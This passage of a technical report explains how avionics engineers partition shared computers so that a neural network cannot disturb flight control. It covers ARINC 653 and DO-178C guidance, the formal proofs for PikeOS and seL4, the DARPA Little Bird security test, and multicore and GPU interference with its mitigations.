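Flight control could reject any answer based on an image more than 50 milliseconds old. It would then accept every answer in normal operation and reject the stale ones at 25 and 50 milliseconds. For this check, the network has to send the time of the image with each answer. The time of sending would not be enough. If the network finishes processing the slow image, it sends the answer at 67 milliseconds. At 75 milliseconds, the message is then only eight milliseconds old, but the image is 65 milliseconds old.

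One late answer from the network would probably do little harm, because an aircraft drifting sideways at two metres a second moves 18 centimetres in 90 milliseconds. But if the network stopped, flight control would keep reading the same position, and after five seconds of that drift the aircraft would be ten metres away from it. Flight control could not detect the failure from the repeated position alone, because a working network also produces the same number repeatedly when the aircraft holds its position.

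A run of slow images would cause a different problem. If every image took 22 milliseconds and the network finished each one, it would produce one answer every two frames. At the start of each flight control slot, the image would be 65 to 140 milliseconds old, so flight control would reject every answer. The partitioning would still work, but flight control would have to rely on another source of position, such as a radio signal.

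### Health monitoring and restarts

ARINC 653 also specifies a health monitor, the part of the operating system that detects and responds to faults such as an illegal write, a division by zero or a missed deadline. The configuration tables set the response to each fault, which may be to ignore it, restart one process, restart the whole partition or reset the computer. A partition restart can be cold, which reinitialises everything, or warm, which can reuse some of what is already in memory.

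Krodel and Romanski explain that the time spent handling an error should come from the partition that caused it, even when the kernel does the work. If the network divides by zero just before its slot ends, the kernel should wait until the network's next slot to handle the error. If the kernel can't wait, the timetable needs a margin for the delay.

A restart can therefore take several frames. In the example, reloading 30 megabytes of weights at one gigabyte a second would take 30 milliseconds, or two of the network's slots. If the reload started at 60 milliseconds, the first new answer would reach flight control at 175 milliseconds. Until then, flight control would need the age check to avoid using the old answer. The network might also fail again if the input that caused the fault were still present.

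Krodel also describes an option in which the system suspends the faulty partition and switches to a configuration where a substitute partition runs a simpler algorithm to get the aircraft home. For a neural network, the substitute could be a conventional backup function. But this kind of health monitor would not switch to the backup when the network gives a plausible wrong answer. A network can misread runway markings without writing to forbidden memory or missing a deadline, so the monitor would have no fault to detect.

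### Compliance and robust partitioning

An operating system can comply with ARINC 653 without meeting DO-178C's conditions. A later edition of ARINC 653, quoted by Rapita Systems, states, "It must not be construed that compliance to ARINC 653 assures robust partitioning." The standard defines the services that applications can call, but not all the hardware and software requirements for partitioning, and it gives no guidance on how to implement partitioning properly. Two operating systems could offer the same calls while only one stopped a direct memory copy at the end of a slot.

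Krodel had reached the same conclusion in 2004. The report adds that suppliers implement the standard in very different ways, which makes assessment harder for certification authorities. Some schedule a partition's tasks in the kernel, while others schedule them in the partition itself. Kernel scheduling is simpler to build but enlarges the kernel and slows every scheduling call.

Applicants therefore need separate evidence that the partitioning works on their own hardware and configuration. Rapita Systems considers this challenging but largely solved for single-core processors, and much harder when several cores run at once. Krodel and Romanski recommend that assessors assume a partition may contain code written to defeat the protection.

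## How partitioning is verified, from certification tests to the Little Bird helicopter

A tester who expects a partition to contain hostile code needs to know what counts as a breach. Rushby's "gold standard" is that partitioning should contain faults as well as an idealised system with separate computers and dedicated lines would. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) sets nearly the same goal. It defines robust partitioning as isolation equivalent to that of separate computers "in all circumstances", including hardware failures and design errors.

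Rushby divided the standard into two parts. Under spatial partitioning, software in one partition can't change another partition's software or private data, or command its devices. Under temporal partitioning, it can't affect the service another partition gets from a shared resource, including the resource's speed and when and for how long that partition can use it. A neural network that fills the cache and slows the next partition therefore breaches Rushby's standard, although DO-178C's wording leaves the point arguable.

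Testers can't run tests on an imaginary set of computers, so they use the Rockwell Collins benchmark and first run a partition with the neighbouring partitions empty. Developers can then test flight control on the real computer before the network exists, using a simple stub to send it estimates. If the partitioning works, their results remain valid when the network replaces the stub, provided they also tested how flight control responds to the estimates the network might send.

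### Di Vito's theorem

Di Vito turned the comparison with separate computers into mathematics. In his model, a computation is a list of commands, *c*. Each command belongs to one application, reads some memory locations, calculates something and writes the results to other locations. Running the list produces a trace, T(*c*), which records every result and the application that computed it. A purge function, P, keeps one application's entries and deletes the rest. The applications are fully partitioned if, for every application *a*:

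P(T(*c*), *a*) = T(P(*c*, *a*))

The left side gives *a*'s results when all the applications run together, and the right side gives its results when it runs alone. If the two differ, another application has affected *a*.

Suppose flight control stores 2 in location 1, the network stores 7 in location 2, and flight control then doubles the number in location 1. The full trace is 2, 7, 4, and flight control's part of it is 2, 4. Flight control also produces 2, 4 when it runs alone, so the equation holds. If the network stores its 7 in location 1 by mistake, flight control doubles the 7 and its part of the trace becomes 2, 14, so the equation no longer holds.

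Di Vito then stated an access policy under which each location belongs to at most one application and every command uses only locations that its application may read or write. He proved that any list of commands obeying this policy satisfies the equation, and the PVS theorem prover checked the proof. Engineers can therefore establish spatial partitioning by showing that their kernel enforces the policy, without considering every possible combination of programs.

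Like the Rockwell Collins benchmark, the equation is too strict for applications that cooperate. Di Vito split the requirement in two rather than exempt messages from the equation, which he thought might exempt too much. One part protects each application's memory from direct interference by other applications, and the second protects the data the kernel holds while it passes messages.

Both parts still use the comparison with separate computers. A shared computer may do only what separate computers could also have done, apart from small differences in scheduling.

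The model doesn't cover time, so a system could satisfy it even if a network ran past the end of its time slot. It also describes designs, not finished code. Di Vito's full account, *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, applies the model to three candidate designs, each a simplified version of features found in real systems.

### Listing what the partitions share

Applicants for certification seldom start from a formal proof of partitioning. According to Rapita Systems, RTCA wrote DO-297, its guidance on integrated modular avionics, to fill the assurance gap that ARINC 653 leaves. EASA accepts DO-297 with some additions.

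*Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations* (Krodel and Romanski, 2008) explains how to assess a system's vulnerability to partitioning breaches. The handbook reports research for the FAA and is not FAA policy. Engineers first list everything the partitions share, including main memory, caches, processor registers and message queues. They then trace which applications depend on each resource, look for every way an error could spread through it, and choose a protection against each one.

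The following table is a simplified, invented example for a computer that runs flight control and a neural network on one processor core. The last column shows how a test program in the network's partition could try to break each protection.

| Shared resource | How the network could disturb flight control | Protection | What the test program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Writes outside its own area | Memory permissions | Tries to write to memory it doesn't own |
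| Processor time | Runs past the end of its slot | Slot timer | Loops endlessly |
| Message buffers | Sends messages faster than flight control reads them | Separate, fixed-size buffer for each channel | Sends messages without stopping |
| Devices | Commands a device that flight control uses | Table of permitted devices | Tries to use forbidden devices |
| Kernel memory | Creates so many threads that the kernel has no room for others | Quota for each partition | Creates threads until the kernel refuses |
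| Direct memory access | Starts a copy that continues into flight control's slot | Kernel stops the copy | Starts a long copy just before its slot ends |

The engineers then give their choices to the safety engineers, who check that the protections reduce the hazards and don't add new ones. For example, resetting the whole computer after any illegal write would protect flight control's memory, but a faulty network could then shut down flight control repeatedly. Restarting only the network's partition would avoid this.

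The tracing also shows where a single hardware failure could disable several applications. If flight control and its backup depend on the same memory chip, the integrator may have to put them on different computers.

### Testing with a partition that misbehaves

To test the protections, engineers first run flight control with known inputs while the network's partition is empty, and record its outputs and timing. They then load the test program into the network's partition and repeat the run.

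Partitioning tests have to check flight control as well as the partition that misbehaves. Rushby points out that a function can damage another's memory and still work normally, so its own tests might never reveal the fault. He therefore recommends partitioning even between functions of the same software level.

The testers also need evidence that the misbehaviour took place. A compiler might remove a pointless write to forbidden memory when it optimises the test program. Flight control would then be undisturbed even though the protection had not been tested. If the health monitor logged the blocked write, that would rule this out.

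Timing results are harder to judge. Suppose flight control takes at most 6.2 milliseconds of its ten-millisecond slot when the other partition is empty. An endless loop in that partition makes no difference, but a program that fills the cache raises the time to 7.1 milliseconds. Under the strictest reading of the Rockwell Collins standard, the partitioning has failed, because flight control's performance has changed. If the engineers had allowed one millisecond for cache effects, they could argue that the protection worked as designed, but they would still have to show that no other program could cause a delay longer than that.

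Krodel and Romanski also recommend testing the system in multiple failure scenarios, because many shared computers have health monitors and recovery functions. In this example, a tester could make the network's partition fail each time it restarts and check that flight control keeps its full slot.

None of these tests depends on what the network has learned. The network's weights determine which numbers it computes, but its program can reach memory, devices and the kernel only through the same instructions as any other program, and the protections apply to those instructions whatever caused them. Once testers know that the processor blocks the network's partition from writing to flight control's memory, they don't need to find out which camera image might trigger an attempt.

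This makes retraining easier to manage. EASA allows applicants to take credit for "composability", meaning that integrating a new application does not invalidate what they have already verified about the others. An applicant who replaced the network's weights would still have to analyse the effects of the change and check that the new version fits its allotted memory and time. But the applicant wouldn't have to repeat the memory-protection tests for every new set of weights.

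The argument covers only the resources on the engineers' list. If a new version of the network uses a graphics processor, the engineers have to add that processor, its driver and its route to memory to it. The test program must also load each shared resource at least as heavily as the network could. This is much harder to ensure when several processor cores use the same memory at once.

### Coupling and configuration tables

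Engineers run misbehaving programs to test whether partitions hold, but they also have to check the connections they have deliberately allowed. Data coupling occurs when one component depends on data that another controls. Control coupling occurs when one component influences whether or when another runs. DO-178C requires tests to cover both kinds at Levels A to C, and Krodel and Romanski expect suppliers to provide coupling analyses to the company that integrates the system.

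In the runway example, the data coupling includes the centreline estimate, its units and the time of the image. There may also be unintended control coupling. For example, a programmer might make flight control wait for a new estimate before it calculates the next steering command. If the network stops, flight control waits indefinitely, even though the network hasn't touched flight control's memory or used its processor time. The kernel can't prevent this because flight control is running its own code as written. An analysis of control coupling should find the dependency, and the programmer can then add a time limit to the wait.

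The configuration tables need checking too, since the kernel enforces whatever they contain. EASA expects a table to have the same software level as the component that uses it, so a Level A kernel needs a Level A table, even if the table describes a Level D network.

Suppose the requirements give flight control memory pages 10 to 19 and the network pages 20 to 49, but an engineer types 19 instead of 20 as the start of the network's area. Both partitions can now write to page 19. A test program in the network's partition is still blocked from writing to page 12. A tester who uses the table to decide which pages are forbidden won't try page 19, because the table assigns it to the network. A program that compares every pair of memory areas would find the overlap. Similar programs can look for overlapping time slots, or for channels that appear in the table but not in the design.

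EASA may require the developer to qualify such a program, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. Qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that generates the table for a Level A component needs TQL-1 if nothing else would catch its mistakes. A tool that only checks the table needs TQL-4 or TQL-5, depending on how much other work it replaces. It may therefore be cheaper to generate the table with an unqualified tool and check it with a qualified one.

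### A proof for one part of a commercial kernel

A formal proof can cover everything a program might do, within the limits of the proof's assumptions, while tests can cover only some of it.

In *Proving Memory Separation in a Microkernel by Code Level Verification*, Baumann, Bormer and colleagues examined the memory manager of PikeOS, a commercial separation kernel that Airbus uses in parts of the A350 and A400M. The memory manager supplies the memory where the kernel keeps its own records about each partition. The team included engineers from SYSGO, which sells PikeOS.

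Each partition has a pool of memory pages for this purpose. When the network creates a thread, for example, the kernel takes a page from the network's pool to record it, and returns the page when the thread ends. If a programming error made the kernel take the page from flight control's pool instead, the partitions would no longer be separate inside the kernel, even if the memory management unit kept the applications apart.

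The team wrote precise conditions into the source code and used Microsoft's VCC tool to prove that the code always meets them. The proof established that the memory manager allocates and frees pages correctly, that a thread can allocate or free only its own partition's memory, and that no call to the manager changes which memory belongs to which partition.

They then used these properties in a pencil-and-paper proof about the kernel as a whole. The memory is correctly divided when the kernel starts. At every later step, the kernel runs either a memory-manager function, which VCC has shown to preserve the division, or other code. If the other code also preserves it, the memory stays correctly divided for as long as the kernel runs.

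The weak point is the team's assumption that the rest of the kernel stays within the current partition's memory, which is much of what a complete proof would have to establish. They had verified some of the other functions and relied on the design and code inspection for the rest. Their result rules out one important source of error but doesn't prove that PikeOS as a whole separates memory. It also doesn't cover communication between partitions, although the team saw no major obstacle to adding it.

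The published example is a simplified version of the memory manager, and the team verified the more complex original in the same way. The specification and proofs for the example took about two person-months, which suggests that a supplier could realistically prove selected parts of a kernel. DO-178C's supplement on formal methods allows applicants to use such proofs as evidence.

### The seL4 proofs

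*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a proof that the 10,000 lines of C in seL4, an open-source kernel, behave only as the kernel's specification allows. Further proofs establish what the specification implies for the programs that run on the kernel.

A program on seL4 can use a kernel object, such as a memory area or a message channel, only if it holds a capability, which is a reference to the object combined with a set of access rights. The first further proof shows that no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it. The second, called integrity, shows that a component can't change data, directly or through the kernel, unless the policy allows it.

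Suppose the policy lets the network act on flight control only by sending it messages through one channel. Under the integrity theorem, the network can then change only its own data, flight control's message buffer and the state of the flight-control thread that receives the message. The thread's state is included because a message can wake a thread waiting for it, which is a form of control coupling.

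A third proof covers confidentiality and requires a more restrictive configuration. It shows that a component can't learn anything about another component without permission, except possibly through timing.

Engineers can still configure a proved kernel wrongly. A running system like those Klein and colleagues built contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. Their tools generate the configuration from a diagram of components and connections, along with a proof that the configuration allows the same connections as the diagram. This is a much stronger check than comparing memory areas for overlap, but it does not show that the diagram itself is right.

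### What the proofs assume

The next table compares the assumptions behind the two results.

| | PikeOS memory manager | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the kernel | Must stay within the current partition's memory | Included in the proofs, apart from the kernel's start-up code |
| Compiler | Must translate the code correctly | No assumption on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors, where the proofs reach the machine code |
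| Hardware | Must meet its specification, with no faults or flipped bits | Must match the proofs' model, which simplifies the memory management unit and caches |
| Configuration | Must divide the memory correctly at start-up | Must meet the theorems' conditions, and the program that sets it up must match its verified model |
| Timing | Not covered; nothing may interrupt the memory manager's functions | Limits on the duration of kernel operations, but no proof against timing channels |

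The entries for seL4's start-up code, simplified hardware model and timing channels come from *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), so later work may have removed some of these limits. The 64-bit RISC-V proof came after the 2018 account, and the developers announced it in microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

The hardware assumptions matter on an aircraft, where radiation can flip a bit and move a partition's boundary. Proving that the kernel's code is correct doesn't prevent this. Rushby suggested using a memory management unit that checks addresses without translating them, so that a breach would require two faults.

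Neither result establishes temporal partitioning in Rushby's sense. The seL4 white paper reports an upper limit on how long every kernel operation takes, provided engineers configure the kernel appropriately. Engineers can use this limit in the timetable, but it doesn't cover the delay caused by a filled cache.

### The Little Bird experiment

The Unmanned Little Bird is a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hired professional security testers to attack it under the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. They gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it wherever they chose. Its designers had built it for safety but not to resist attackers.

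The helicopter had two main computers. The flight computer read the sensors and controlled the aircraft, while the mission computer communicated with the ground and handled camera-based navigation. The mission computer ran all its functions as a single application on Linux, an operating system far too large to verify the way seL4's developers had verified their kernel.

Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software in stages. They first put the whole system into a virtual machine on seL4, which let them divide it but added no protection. They then split it into partitions and gave each one only the connections it needed. Finally, they rewrote the mission manager, encryption and ground communication software in a language that prevents many common memory errors. They left the camera software on Linux in its own partition and assumed that it had security flaws.

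The testers then attacked again, with all the source code and documentation and access to all the aircraft's external communications. DARPA's researchers also gave them root access to the camera partition, and so full control of its Linux system, to simulate an attack that had already succeeded there.

In February 2017, the Little Bird helicopter flew a routine mission near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus that had entered the computer during maintenance. It completed the course autonomously, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

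The testers could do anything they wanted inside the camera partition, but they couldn't break out of it into other components. According to Klein and colleagues, the worst they could do was send incorrect data to the mission manager. The mission manager checked that data, so the designers did not rely on separation alone.

This tested containment more severely than a faulty neural network normally would, because the testers knew how the system worked and were looking for weaknesses, whereas a network might write to the wrong address by accident. They failed to escape the camera partition, which is good evidence that the engineers had not overlooked an obvious way out. The experiment also showed that engineers who don't specialize in formal proof can add a verified kernel to an existing aircraft.

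One flight provides very little evidence about the probability of a breach. Even if such attacks succeeded 95% of the time, a single attempt would have a one-in-twenty chance of failing. The case for the separation therefore rests mainly on the proofs and the design, and the attack served as a check on their assumptions. A different kernel or configuration would need its own evidence.

The experiment also did not test whether untrusted software could share a processor with flight control without delaying it, because flight control ran on its own computer. A Level D neural network running in the time slot next to a Level A function's would depend on temporal partitioning much more than Little Bird's camera software did.

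Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their method can establish only properties that the arrangement of components enforces. It can ensure that camera data reaches the mission manager through one channel and that nothing bypasses the mission manager's checks, but it cannot ensure that those checks would catch a wrong position that looks plausible.

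## Multicore processors and neural-network accelerators

On the Little Bird, flight control had its own computer, so the camera software could not slow it down. On a shared computer with one processor core, partitions take turns and a timer ends each turn. Neural networks often need more computing power than one core provides. The chips that provide it run several programs at the same time, and those programs compete for access to the same memory. One partition can therefore slow another even when it stays within its allotted time and memory.

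Avionics companies face this problem even without neural networks. Ruiz reports in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* that single-core processors are becoming scarce and that suppliers had begun adopting multicore ones by the early 2010s. Rapita Systems points out that DO-178C, DO-297 and ARINC 653 all assumed a single core.

### How one core slows another

Each core in a typical multicore processor has a small private cache. The cores share a larger cache, the connections that carry data across the chip, and the controller for main memory. If flight control runs on one core and a neural network runs on another, the network's weights can displace flight control's data from the shared cache, and flight control's requests to main memory then have to wait behind the network's.

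Software on one core can cause another core to lose data from its private cache. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, modelled the Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer, using a method called PHYLOG. In this method, engineers describe the routes that data can take through the hardware, calculate which routes could delay each other, and run small test programs to check the result. They identified the shared cache, the bus, main memory and each core's private cache as possible sources of interference. On this chip, any data in a private cache must also be in the shared cache. If the neural network displaces flight control's data from the shared cache, the chip may also remove it from flight control's private cache.

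Keeping shared data consistent can also cause delays. When a core on NXP's T2080 processor reads shared data, the hardware checks the private caches for outdated copies. Rapita Systems warns that too many of these checks can slow the software on other cores.

Cores on the same processor don't always get equal access to memory. Rapita Systems found that the same tests took almost 70% longer on one core than on another, though it had expected equal times. The slower core's memory requests apparently had to wait for the other's. A developer who times a program on the faster core therefore can't assume that it will meet its deadline on the slower one.

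### A network's memory traffic

Suppose a vision network has 25 million weights of one byte each and processes 30 camera images a second. The weights take up 25 megabytes, far more than a one-megabyte cache can hold, so the processor reads them from main memory for every image. These reads total 25 × 30 = 750 megabytes a second, not counting the images and the network's intermediate results.

The average understates the load on other programs. If the network finishes each image in 12 milliseconds and then waits for the next one, it reads its 25 megabytes at about 2.1 gigabytes a second. A ten-millisecond flight-control window can fall entirely within that burst.

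Suppose flight control, running alone, needs 8 milliseconds of its 10-millisecond window: 4 to calculate and 4 to wait for memory. If the network's memory traffic doubles every wait, flight control spends 8 milliseconds waiting. It then needs 12 milliseconds in total and overruns its window by 2 milliseconds.

The network hasn't written to flight control's memory or run on flight control's core. The timer makes the problem worse because it stops flight control at ten milliseconds but leaves the network running on its own core. Flight control can slow down by a factor of at most 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 and still finish on time.

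### AC 20-193 and AMC 20-193

In 2016, the Certification Authorities Software Team addressed multicore processors in its position paper CAST-32A. LDRA's *Following the recommendations of A(M)C 20-193* describes it as the group's last such paper. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), have since replaced it. Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview* calls the two documents "substantially identical". Like DO-178C, they describe an acceptable way to comply with the regulations but are not regulations themselves.

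The multicore objectives in FAA AC 20-193 and EASA AMC 20-193 apply to a processor with at least two active cores if any of its applications, or the hardware, is at Level A, B or C. They would therefore not apply to a Level D neural network running alone on a Level D processor, but they would apply if that processor also ran Level A flight control.

The FAA divides robust partitioning into resource partitioning and time partitioning. Robust resource partitioning includes DO-178C's conditions on contamination and on failures of hardware that only one partition uses. It also requires that partitions not "consume more than their allocations of shared resources". This requirement covers contention for caches and buses, which DO-178C's wording doesn't clearly cover.

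Under robust time partitioning, no partition uses more than its allotted execution time on its own core, whether the other active cores are all idle or all busy. This must result from mitigating the interference, so a timer that cuts flight control off at ten milliseconds isn't enough. Some slowdown is allowed. For example, flight control could take eight milliseconds alone and up to 9.5 when the network is also running, and still stay within its ten-millisecond allotment.

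The highest level on the processor determines which of these objectives apply.

| What the applicant must do | Level A or B | Level C |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the use of the cores and shared resources, and state whether the platform will provide robust partitioning | Yes | Yes |
| Fix and document the processor's settings | Yes | Yes |
| Identify interference channels and verify the protection against them | Yes | Optional if the safety analysis doesn't require robust partitioning |
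| Allocate shared resources and verify that total demand doesn't exceed them | Yes | No |
| Verify that all software works and finishes on time with everything running | Yes | Yes |
| Test data and control coupling between components, including across cores | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and contain failures inside the processor | Yes | No |
| Summarise how the evidence meets the objectives | Yes | Yes |

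An interference channel is a property of the platform that may let software on one core affect software on another. Applicants need no protection against a channel if they show that it can't affect the software in its final configuration.

Robust partitioning lets an applicant test flight-control software and find its worst-case execution time without running software on the other cores. An applicant who can't show robust partitioning may still use the processor, but may test a component separately only if the design prevents or mitigates the interference that affects it. The applicant must test the remaining components on the actual processor with all the software running in its final configuration. The applicant must also determine their worst-case execution times by analysis and confirm them with tests under the same conditions. A Level C applicant who skips the interference analysis must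 test every component this way.

Without robust partitioning, updating a network is also harder. A wider layer could increase memory traffic and slow flight control, so the applicant would need to repeat the combined tests. New weights in a network of the same size are less of a concern, because the processor still reads the same number of bytes.

### Measured slowdowns

Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *SP-IMPact*, measured contention on a Xilinx evaluation board with a Zynq UltraScale+ chip, whose four Arm Cortex-A53 cores run at 1.2 gigahertz and share a one-megabyte cache. They ran a short image-processing program on one core while the other three wrote continuously to a one-megabyte buffer. The program's running time rose by a factor of 2.25, from 4.37 to 9.83 milliseconds.

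Sullivan, Manley and colleagues (2024), in *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems*, produced a much larger slowdown on a Raspberry Pi 4, which has four Cortex-A72 cores. They had already divided the shared cache so that programs on different cores couldn't displace each other's data, but the cache consists of several banks, and each can serve only a limited number of requests at once. The test program ran up to 8.7 times slower when programs on the other cores accessed the same bank, and didn't slow down when they accessed a different one. On a second board, with a different processor, the largest slowdown was a factor of 3.5.

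Sullivan and colleagues designed these programs so that their requests would collide in the same bank. A neural network that reads its weights in order spreads its requests across the banks, so it would probably cause less delay. An applicant who claims robust partitioning can't rely on this, because the protection has to hold whatever software the partition contains.

Contention from other cores can also slow neural networks. MASTECS's *A Commercial Solution for Safety-Critical Multicore Timing Analysis* (2021), a white paper about a commercial testing service, reports an experiment with YOLO, a widely used object detector. When tasks on up to seven other cores kept the shared cache busy, YOLO's minimum frame rate fell almost tenfold.

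None of these measurements comes from a certified flight computer, and slowdowns vary greatly with the chip and the program. But the measured slowdowns are large enough that a developer shouldn't assume contention will slow flight control by no more than the factor of 1.25 it can tolerate in the example.

### Dividing the cache

Each page of memory can occupy only certain parts of the shared cache, called colours. In cache colouring, the operating system or hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one computer) gives each partition pages from its own set of colours, so the neural network can't displace flight control's data from the cache.

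Cache colouring leaves each partition with a smaller cache. Costa and colleagues found that their image program ran 1.45 times slower with two of the eight colours, even when the other cores were idle. A program that mostly did arithmetic lost no measurable time. Colouring also doesn't stop the partitions from competing for the bus and main memory. With four colours, the image program still took 1.80 times as long under contention as it did alone with the whole cache.

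The next table applies these factors to the eight-millisecond flight-control task. The factors come from a different program, so the results indicate only the rough size of the possible effect.

| Cache available to the program | Other cores | Slowdown measured by Costa and colleagues | Time for an 8 ms task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no division | Busy | 2.25 | 18.0 ms |
| Two of eight colours | Busy | 1.94 | 15.5 ms |
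| Four of eight colours | Busy | 1.80 | 14.4 ms |
| Two of eight colours | Idle | 1.45 | 11.6 ms |
| Five of eight colours | Idle | 1.18 | 9.4 ms |

Only the last row fits in the ten-millisecond window. With two colours, flight control would miss its deadline because of the protection alone.

### Limiting memory bandwidth

Another remedy is to limit how many times each core can access memory in a short period, typically a millisecond. A hardware counter tracks the accesses, and the system pauses any core that reaches its limit.

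In the example, a limit of 0.75 megabytes per millisecond would let the network read its 25 megabytes in about 33 milliseconds. It could still process 30 images a second, but each answer would arrive 21 milliseconds later than before, leaving no spare time between images. At 0.5 megabytes per millisecond, each image would take 50 milliseconds, and the rate would fall to 20 images a second.

Limits set by software can reduce performance far more. Sullivan and colleagues cite an earlier study that kept a protected program's slowdown to 1.1 times but made the restricted programs up to 300 times slower. One reason is that a core can use its whole budget in a burst at the start of each period, so the budget has to be very small to prevent harm. Sullivan and colleagues designed a hardware limiter that works on each cache bank separately. Ordinary restricted programs ran up to 3.66 times faster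 with it than with a limiter that ignored the banks. But the researchers tested their limiter on a simulated chip, and a developer can't add it to an existing processor.

### Idling the other cores

The simplest protection is to leave the other cores idle while flight control runs, which removes their traffic but wastes processing time. Suppose a four-core processor repeats a 50-millisecond schedule with two 10-millisecond windows for flight control. Idling three cores during both windows loses 60 of the 200 milliseconds of core time in each cycle, or 30%. The neural network might still fit, because the gaps between windows are 15 milliseconds long and each image takes 12 milliseconds to process.

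Khelassi and colleagues tried a version that pauses a program only when necessary. On a Raspberry Pi 4, they ran a matrix multiplication, the main operation in most neural networks, every 100 milliseconds with a 30-millisecond deadline. A second program that wrote heavily to memory ran every 200 milliseconds. About half of the 100 multiplications missed their deadline, but none did when a monitoring program paused the second program whenever its processor use exceeded a threshold.

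The result needs some caution because the paper's descriptions conflict on whether the two programs ran on the same core. If they did, some of the delay came from sharing processor time rather than competing for memory. The monitoring program also checked only every 50 milliseconds, so a multiplication could miss its 30-millisecond deadline before the next check. A schedule that idles the other cores in advance doesn't have this weakness.

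### Graphics processors and other accelerators

An accelerator takes over most of a network's arithmetic, but it can still compete with flight control for access to shared main memory. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026), Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues from ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse write that aeronautics is "not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators". They therefore run small and medium-sized networks on ordinary processor cores.

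The multicore guidance's objectives don't apply to interactions between cores linked only by conventional avionics data buses, and this exception includes graphics processors (GPUs) that work under another core's control. The same passage excludes cores linked by shared memory, a shared cache or an on-chip interconnect from this exception. An applicant whose GPU reads weights from the main memory used by flight control therefore shouldn't count on it. Rapita Systems describes the exception as an exemption for GPUs under the control of an ordinary processor. Read broadly, that description would cover almost any accelerator, including those the passage excludes.

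An IOMMU can keep an accelerator's direct memory access out of flight control's memory, but it doesn't limit how fast the accelerator reads from the addresses it may use. An accelerator confined to the network's own 25 megabytes could still slow every other user of the memory. The IOMMU is itself a shared resource that can cause delays, and Costa and colleagues note that existing analysis tools often leave it out.

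Some accelerators also can't stop partway through a job. *Joint Scheduling of Multi-Band Radar Sensing and DNN Inference for Cross-Stage Parallelism* (2026) assumes this in its model of a multicore accelerator. Suppose the network's slot ends at 25 milliseconds and its program starts a four-millisecond job at 24. The timer stops the program at 25, but the accelerator keeps reading memory until 28, during flight control's slot. The designers could forbid new jobs in the last four milliseconds, but then no job could start during more than a quarter of a 15-millisecond slot. They could also divide the work into shorter jobs. Either way, they need a reliable upper limit on how long a job can take.

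Manufacturers don't always publish enough information to establish a worst-case delay. Khelassi and colleagues had to represent the Raspberry Pi's GPU as a single block, partly because the GPU lacked documentation. If a GPU orders its jobs by an undisclosed rule, engineers can measure how long a job usually waits, but they can't determine the longest possible wait from the design.

Closed-source GPU drivers cause a similar problem. A driver that kept a Level A function and a Level D network apart on a shared GPU would need Level A evidence, but the applicant can't trace requirements to source code that the supplier won't release. Reserving the GPU for the network removes the need to partition it, but the operating system kernel must still control which memory the GPU can access.

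### Experiments on isolating inference

*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tests three NVIDIA methods for sharing a GPU between neural networks. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run together with less switching between them but reserves no part of the GPU for any of them. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both the processing units and the memory in hardware. Green Contexts use software to divide only the processing units.

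The researchers found the highest rate at which each of six image-recognition networks could run alone without a late result. They then held one copy at that rate while gradually speeding up another on the same GPU. On the A100, a large general-purpose GPU, MIG kept late results close to zero for a medium-sized network. A larger network still produced some late results when the other copy ran fast, so even hardware division didn't isolate the copies completely. MPS often reduced late results, but the researchers judged it unsuitable for highly critical systems because it doesn't provide true isolation.

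Green Contexts initially performed poorly on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. Each network had its own half of the processing units, but the two networks together pushed the computer towards its 20-watt power limit. The GPU then cut its clock speed, at times to about half the maximum, and both networks slowed down. The isolation was nearly ideal when the researchers repeated the test on the more powerful Orin AGX, with the same number of processing units per network and a fixed clock speed.

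Power can therefore act as an interference channel even when two programs use separate processing units. The FAA asks applicants to identify features that change a processor's speed to save energy, and this experiment shows why they matter. The good result on the AGX is weaker evidence about memory interference, because Green Contexts don't divide memory. The competing programs were ordinary neural networks, and a program written to flood the memory might have caused more delay.

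Partitioning also reduces speed. On the Orin Nano, limiting the ConvNeXt-Large network to half of the processing units reduced its highest reliable rate from 33 images a second to 18. Martín and colleagues consider MIG's inability to resize partitions while programs run a drawback. This would matter less on an aircraft, since avionics developers normally fix such allocations in advance.

An accelerator can also protect a network's timing from other software. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) compared the same task on the GPU and the CPU cores of one chip. The GPU took about 10.6 milliseconds however busy the CPU cores were. On the CPU cores, the time rose from 33.4 milliseconds at 25% load to more than 70 milliseconds at higher loads. With several kinds of load at once, about a quarter of the CPU results took longer than the 100-millisecond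 limit. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the delays.

The paper attributes the GPU's stability to isolated direct memory access and reserved memory bandwidth. This is encouraging for a network that has to meet a deadline. The measurements cover how other software affected the network, but an applicant would also need to know how much the GPU slowed flight control.

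### Bounding a network's own running time

Before engineers can allow for contention, they need to know how long each program takes to run alone. This can be easier to determine for a neural network than for much conventional code. A route planner may search until it finds an acceptable route, so its running time depends on the weather and traffic. A fixed feedforward network passes data through its layers once and performs the same number of multiplications and additions regardless of the values of its inputs and weights.

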